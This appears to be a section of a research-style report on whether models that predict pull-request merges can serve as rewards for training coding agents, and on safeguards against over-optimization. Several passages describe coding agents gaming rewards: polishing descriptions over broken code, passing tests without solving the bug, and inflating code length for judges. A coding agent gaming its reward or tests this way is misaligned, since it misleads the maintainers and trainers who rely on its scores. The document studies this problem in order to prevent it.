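An audit of merge labels could involve running much stronger tests and paying an independent maintainer to review each patch. Auditing a random sample of decided pull requests would give estimates of both *T* and *F*. If the sample contained 100 bad patches and the project had merged 20 of them, the estimate of *F* would be 0.20, give or take about 0.08. The trainer would need a separate sample of that size for every kind of project, account or patch where the rates might differ.

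## Can a model that predicts merges serve as the reward?

Auditing merge labels can correct them but doesn't add new ones. When labels are scarce, a learned reward model can predict each new attempt's chance of being merged, and that prediction can serve as the reward.

A model that predicts merges is appealing as a reward mainly because it is fast. Wang and colleagues report that the OpenHands critic takes about 1.1 seconds to score a segment of an agent's work. At that rate, 50 copies could score the roughly 800,000 attempts in the SWE-RL training run in about five hours.

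### Fitting and testing a predictor

For each past pull request, the model outputs a probability *p* that it was merged. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labeled examples:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the model predicts a 90% chance that a pull request will be merged, the loss is 0.11 if maintainers merge it and 2.30 if they close it, so confident mistakes are penalized most heavily. With enough data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability *p* equals the actual merge rate among pull requests that have the same inputs. A model trained without the code as input can therefore only learn an average over working and broken patches.

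Accuracy is a poor test of a merge predictor, because a model that always predicts a merge is right most of the time. The AUC measures how often the model scores a merged pull request above a closed one. Suppose it scores three merged pull requests 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two closed ones 0.6 and 0.2. The merged pull request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

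### Predictors built for triage

Most merge predictors are meant to help maintainers decide which pull requests to look at first. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained several such predictors on human and agent pull requests from AIDev. They used only information available when a pull request opens, such as the length of its title and description, the size of the change, and the project's popularity.

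Their best model, a random forest, had an F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines the share of predicted merges that happen with the share of actual merges that the model predicts. Always predicting a merge would score almost the same, 0.957, because projects merged 91.8% of the pull requests in the data. The model's AUC was a modest 0.676. It fell to 0.609 when the team used equal numbers of human and agent pull requests, so part of the model's skill may have come from telling the two groups apart.

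The lengths of the description and title affected the forest's predictions more than most measures of the change's size did. Some of the pull requests it misclassified had clear titles and small changes, but reviewers found that the code did the wrong thing or lacked tests. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using the predictions only as advice, which seems right.

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* tried to predict which of 1,130 closed security-related pull requests from agents had been rejected. Rejections made up 38.3% of the test set, so always predicting a merge would be right 61.7% of the time. Models using structured data, such as description length, agent and type of security work, were right 58% to 61% of the time, while models that read the title and description were right 64% to 71% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which the team prompted but didn't train for the task, identified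 only 18% of the rejections.

The researchers conclude that the text and metadata contain only a limited signal, since rejection also depends on things like the reviewer's expertise and the project's history. None of these models read the code, so the study doesn't show how much the code would improve their predictions.

A predictor can do even better without any code as input. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied 71,677 pull requests from six agents. Its model reached an AUC of 0.741 using only the agent's identity, a task type guessed from the pull request's title, and the number of earlier pull requests in the repository. The AUC was 0.710 on repositories left out of training.

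### Why a good predictor can be a bad reward

For triage, it doesn't matter why a prediction is right. If polished descriptions usually accompany good code, a maintainer can use them to sort the queue. But an agent in training can polish the description without improving the code, and the model then predicts a merge even when the code isn't good.

As an invented example, suppose a reward model starts at 0.50, adds 0.05 if the code works and adds 0.20 if the description is polished. An agent makes four attempts at one bug. The working patch with a polished description gets 0.75, the broken patch with a polished description gets 0.70, the working patch with a plain description gets 0.55, and the broken patch with a plain description gets 0.50. The average is 0.625. GRPO compares each attempt with that average, so it would make the broken, polished patch more likely and the working, plain one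 less likely.

The shortcut could also be a shorter description. In the security study, projects merged 86.4% of the pull requests with descriptions under 36 words and 53.4% of those with descriptions over 69 words. This is partly because Codex, whose work is merged most often, writes short descriptions, and longer descriptions may go with bigger changes. If a reward model learned this pattern, an agent could increase its reward by writing shorter descriptions.

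Yu and colleagues found that the association between merge rate and the "Co-Authored-By" line, which credits a co-author in a commit message, reversed when Codex was excluded. In the full data, projects merged 55.6% of the pull requests with the line and 77.5% of those without it. But Codex supplied half the data, had a high merge rate and rarely used the line. Among the remaining pull requests, those with the line had a merge rate 23.7 percentage points higher than those without it.

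The same reversal appeared in the prediction models. In a logistic regression with few other features, the line multiplied the odds of a merge by about 0.34. When the model also included the agent, the repository's activity and the workflow, the line multiplied the odds by 4.22. An agent trained with the first model as its reward would learn to leave the line out, and one trained with the second would learn to add it, though neither change would improve the code. For Copilot, most pull requests without the line were drafts with a single commit. Among pull requests with several commits in the same repositories, the line made no clear difference.

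A high AUC can also come from facts that the agent can't change. If two projects receive equal numbers of pull requests and one merges 90% of them while the other merges 50%, a model that predicts merges from the project alone has an AUC of 0.74, about the same as Yu and colleagues' model. But it gives all 16 attempts at one issue the same score, which provides no training signal for GRPO. If the model also scores some style of title slightly higher, title style alone determines how the attempts rank. A trainer should therefore measure how well a model ranks attempts at the *same* task, which the overall AUC doesn't show.

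### The OpenHands critic

The critic from Wang and colleagues comes closer to a usable reward because its input includes the agent's messages, commands and edits. Of the 151,837 segments in their data, 9,750 (6%) had a merge label and 5,349 (4%) had a code survival score, the share of a segment's lines that stayed in the merged change.

To learn from the other segments, the team defined 24 "rubrics", which describe behavior in the segment or the user's reply. They include misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, adding features nobody asked for, and being told to undo the work. OpenAI's o3 model labeled every segment without seeing whether the pull request was merged. The team then trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to predict these labels along with the outcome. The critic therefore learns from another model's judgments of the work as well as from maintainers' decisions.

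The table compares the versions. The AUC column uses real outcomes. The last column shows how often the attempt the critic picked from eight passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified.

| What the critic learned from | AUC on real outcomes | Chosen attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test results only | 0.48 for merges, 0.45 for survival | 45.6% |
| Merge labels | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% |
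| Code survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Code survival and rubrics | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark results predicted real outcomes no better than guessing. This is good evidence that passing tests and getting code merged differ enough to need different training data, at least for a model of this size.

The AUCs of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merges aren't directly comparable, because each critic was scored on its own target, and survival may be easier to predict. OpenHands' blog post about the critic, *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), uses this comparison to argue that survival is the stronger signal, but leaves out the 0.64 for merge labels alone. Without rubrics, the two targets gave almost the same AUC.

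The survival result also depends on how the team turned survival into a label. The 0.69 comes from counting a segment as a success only if all its code survived. Counting it as a success if at least half survived gave 0.54, and predicting the exact share that survived gave 0.51.

#### Choosing among attempts

The selection test used only the 148 tasks on which some of the eight attempts passed and others failed, since the choice makes no difference on the rest. Selecting with the critic trained on merge labels alone solved about one task fewer than selecting at random. Adding rubrics raised the pass rate by 15 points, even though it had lowered the AUC on real merges. The two merge-trained critics had the same AUC of 0.64 on the benchmark attempts but differed greatly in how well they chose, which supports the point about ranking within a task.

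The gain from rubrics may overstate how useful they are for training. Four of the eight attempts at each task came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. The best critic beat random choice by 14.8 points when choosing among four attempts from the mixed pool, but by only 3.9 points when all four came from Sonnet and 2.6 when all four came from Opus. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from recognizing which model made each attempt. The comparison isn't exact, since one model's attempts may all pass or all fail, leaving less room to improve on random choice. But in reinforcement learning, all the attempts normally come from the same model, so the smaller gains are more relevant.

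The version trained on survival without rubrics was less reliable. It improved the choice among Sonnet's attempts by 7.0 points but worsened the choice among Opus's by 8.1. A reward model needs to work across such differences because training changes the model it scores.

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to stop early, accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5. They report that this gained 17.7 points over random selection, with an average of 1.35 attempts. The benchmark-trained critic gained 12.9 points on the same measure, even though it did worse than random when choosing among eight attempts. Most of the 17.7 points therefore can't be credited to learning from real outcomes.

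#### Choosing training data

The team used the critic in training only to select examples for another model to imitate. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on equal-sized sets of segments chosen in three ways, then tested it on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Training examples | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 (46.6%) |
| Random segments | 231 (46.2%) |
| Segments with the highest critic scores | 239 (47.8%) |
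| Segments whose code fully survived | 252 (50.4%) |

The critic's selection solved six more tasks than the original model, a difference small enough to be chance. Selecting by real survival solved 19 more, so the critic captured at best about a third of the benefit of using real outcomes. Reinforcement learning would also reward the agent for exploiting the critic's mistakes.

A reward model trained on real-use outcomes could learn to favor behavior nobody would want, such as repeating failed actions. Segments in which the agent kept repeating a failed action were about 20 points less likely to succeed on benchmarks but 6 points more likely to succeed in real use. Risky actions without permission and unrequested features were also associated with slightly better outcomes in real use. Perhaps these behaviors occur in important tasks, which people give up on less easily.

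### Over-optimization

Over-optimization happens when raising a model's score starts to lower the quality the score is supposed to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a language model that answered general requests. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of one large reward model instead and called these the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimized the language model's answers against the smaller models' scores.

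One way to optimize is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, as the OpenHands critic does with eight. The gold reward followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), with *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

*d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, while α and β depend on the reward model. As *d* grows, the gold reward rises and then falls. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it is 0.80 for a choice among 8 answers, peaks at 1.00 for about 150, and falls to 0.66 for 60,000, the largest number the team tried. The imitation's own score rises throughout.

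Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. It usually changes the model much more than choosing among a few answers does, so a critic that is safe for picking one of eight attempts may not be safe as a reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

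Random errors in the score slow progress, as they do in merge labels, but they can't by themselves explain why quality falls. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is a real improvement. Quality falls only when the search reaches outputs whose scores are systematically too high, such as broken patches with polished descriptions.

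More data and larger reward models gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons between answers, the reward models were barely better than chance. Merge labels are a different kind of data, so this threshold may not carry over. If a similar one applies, the .NET team's roughly 788 decisions on Copilot's work would be too few to train a reward model from scratch. OpenHands had 8,203 merge labels for training.

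Trainers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the gold reward the model could reach for a given amount of change. The gold reward was itself a model's score, and the tasks weren't coding, so the exact curves shouldn't be applied to pull requests.

In *The Verification Horizon*, a more recent study of coding, the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages and tried several judges as the reward. Length could inflate the scores from judges that looked at the source code and screenshots, and the models learned to write more and more code. Training with a judge that clicked through the running page gave better test results and kept the code's length stable. A merge predictor that reads a patch without running it resembles the judges that failed.

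In the team's bug-fixing tasks, agents also found ways to pass the tests without properly solving the problem, so the team had to monitor how the agents worked and update the monitor as new tricks appeared. The team concludes that no fixed reward keeps working as the agent improves.

### Safeguards

Leaving the author's details out of the training data can backfire, though it is an obvious precaution given that submitter attributes dominated the merge models of Yoshioka and colleagues. When Yu and colleagues' regression didn't include which agent had written a pull request, the co-author line acted as a proxy for the agent. A reward model trained without names could similarly learn to favor the habits of trusted authors, which an agent can copy more easily than their reputation.

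A better approach is to train the model with the author as an input, then score every attempt with the same author. The model can then attribute some of the difference in merge rates to the author rather than to the author's habits. This only partly solves the problem, because the co-author line still had a misleading effect in a regression that included the agent.

As a stricter measure, the trainer can replace the agent's description with the original issue, which the agent can't edit. This would remove the shortcut in the invented example, although the agent could still try to raise the predicted chance of a merge with comments in the code. The agent would also lose any reward for explaining a change well, which maintainers value.

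The model should also take the repository's code as input, because it has to compare a patch with that code to reward the patch for following local conventions. Giving each repository its own baseline, as *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* does, isn't enough, because a baseline doesn't distinguish between attempts at the same issue.

Tests address the weakness more directly, because they run the code. The trainer can use the predicted chance of a merge as the reward if the tests pass, and 0 if they fail. For the four invented attempts, the table compares this method with hiding the description, assuming that the tests are always right.

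| Attempt | Predictor alone | Description hidden | Multiplied by test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code, plain description | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Working code, polished description | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Broken code, plain description | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Broken code, polished description | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

Hiding the description puts the attempts in the right order, but working code scores only 0.05 higher than broken code. The tests create a much larger gap but still reward polish among the patches that pass. Hiding the description and using the tests together would fix both problems in this case. But real tests also reject some good patches and accept some bad ones, and combining the scores can't correct those errors.

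OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a similar combination for everyday use. The critic blocks obviously broken work before the agent pushes it. An automated reviewer then checks each pull request for bugs and departures from the project's conventions, and a separate agent tries out the changed behavior. A prediction of harm, like Meta's Diff Risk Score, could be another check. Several checks are harder to exploit than one, provided they don't all miss the same problems.

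Any of these models will also go out of date. When Yu and colleagues trained their simple predictor on pull requests from before 15 August 2025 and tested it on later ones, its AUC fell from 0.741 to 0.641. Nobody was training the agents in their data against the predictor, so a reward model could go out of date faster.

Retraining the model on new merge decisions helps most when those decisions are about the current agent's patches, especially ones that the model scored highly and maintainers rejected. The trainer should also submit some patches with average or low scores, with the maintainers' agreement. Otherwise the new training data will leave out good patches that the model underrates.

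The trainer can also use new merge decisions to judge when to stop training. If the model predicts that maintainers will merge 80% of a batch and they merge 60%, the agent has probably learned to raise the model's predictions more than its actual merge rate. About 100 decisions are enough to detect a gap that large, since the merge rate in a sample that size is typically off by about five points. Reliably detecting a five-point gap would take well over a thousand decisions if the trainer also had to compare it with an earlier batch, so a slow drift could go unnoticed for a long time.
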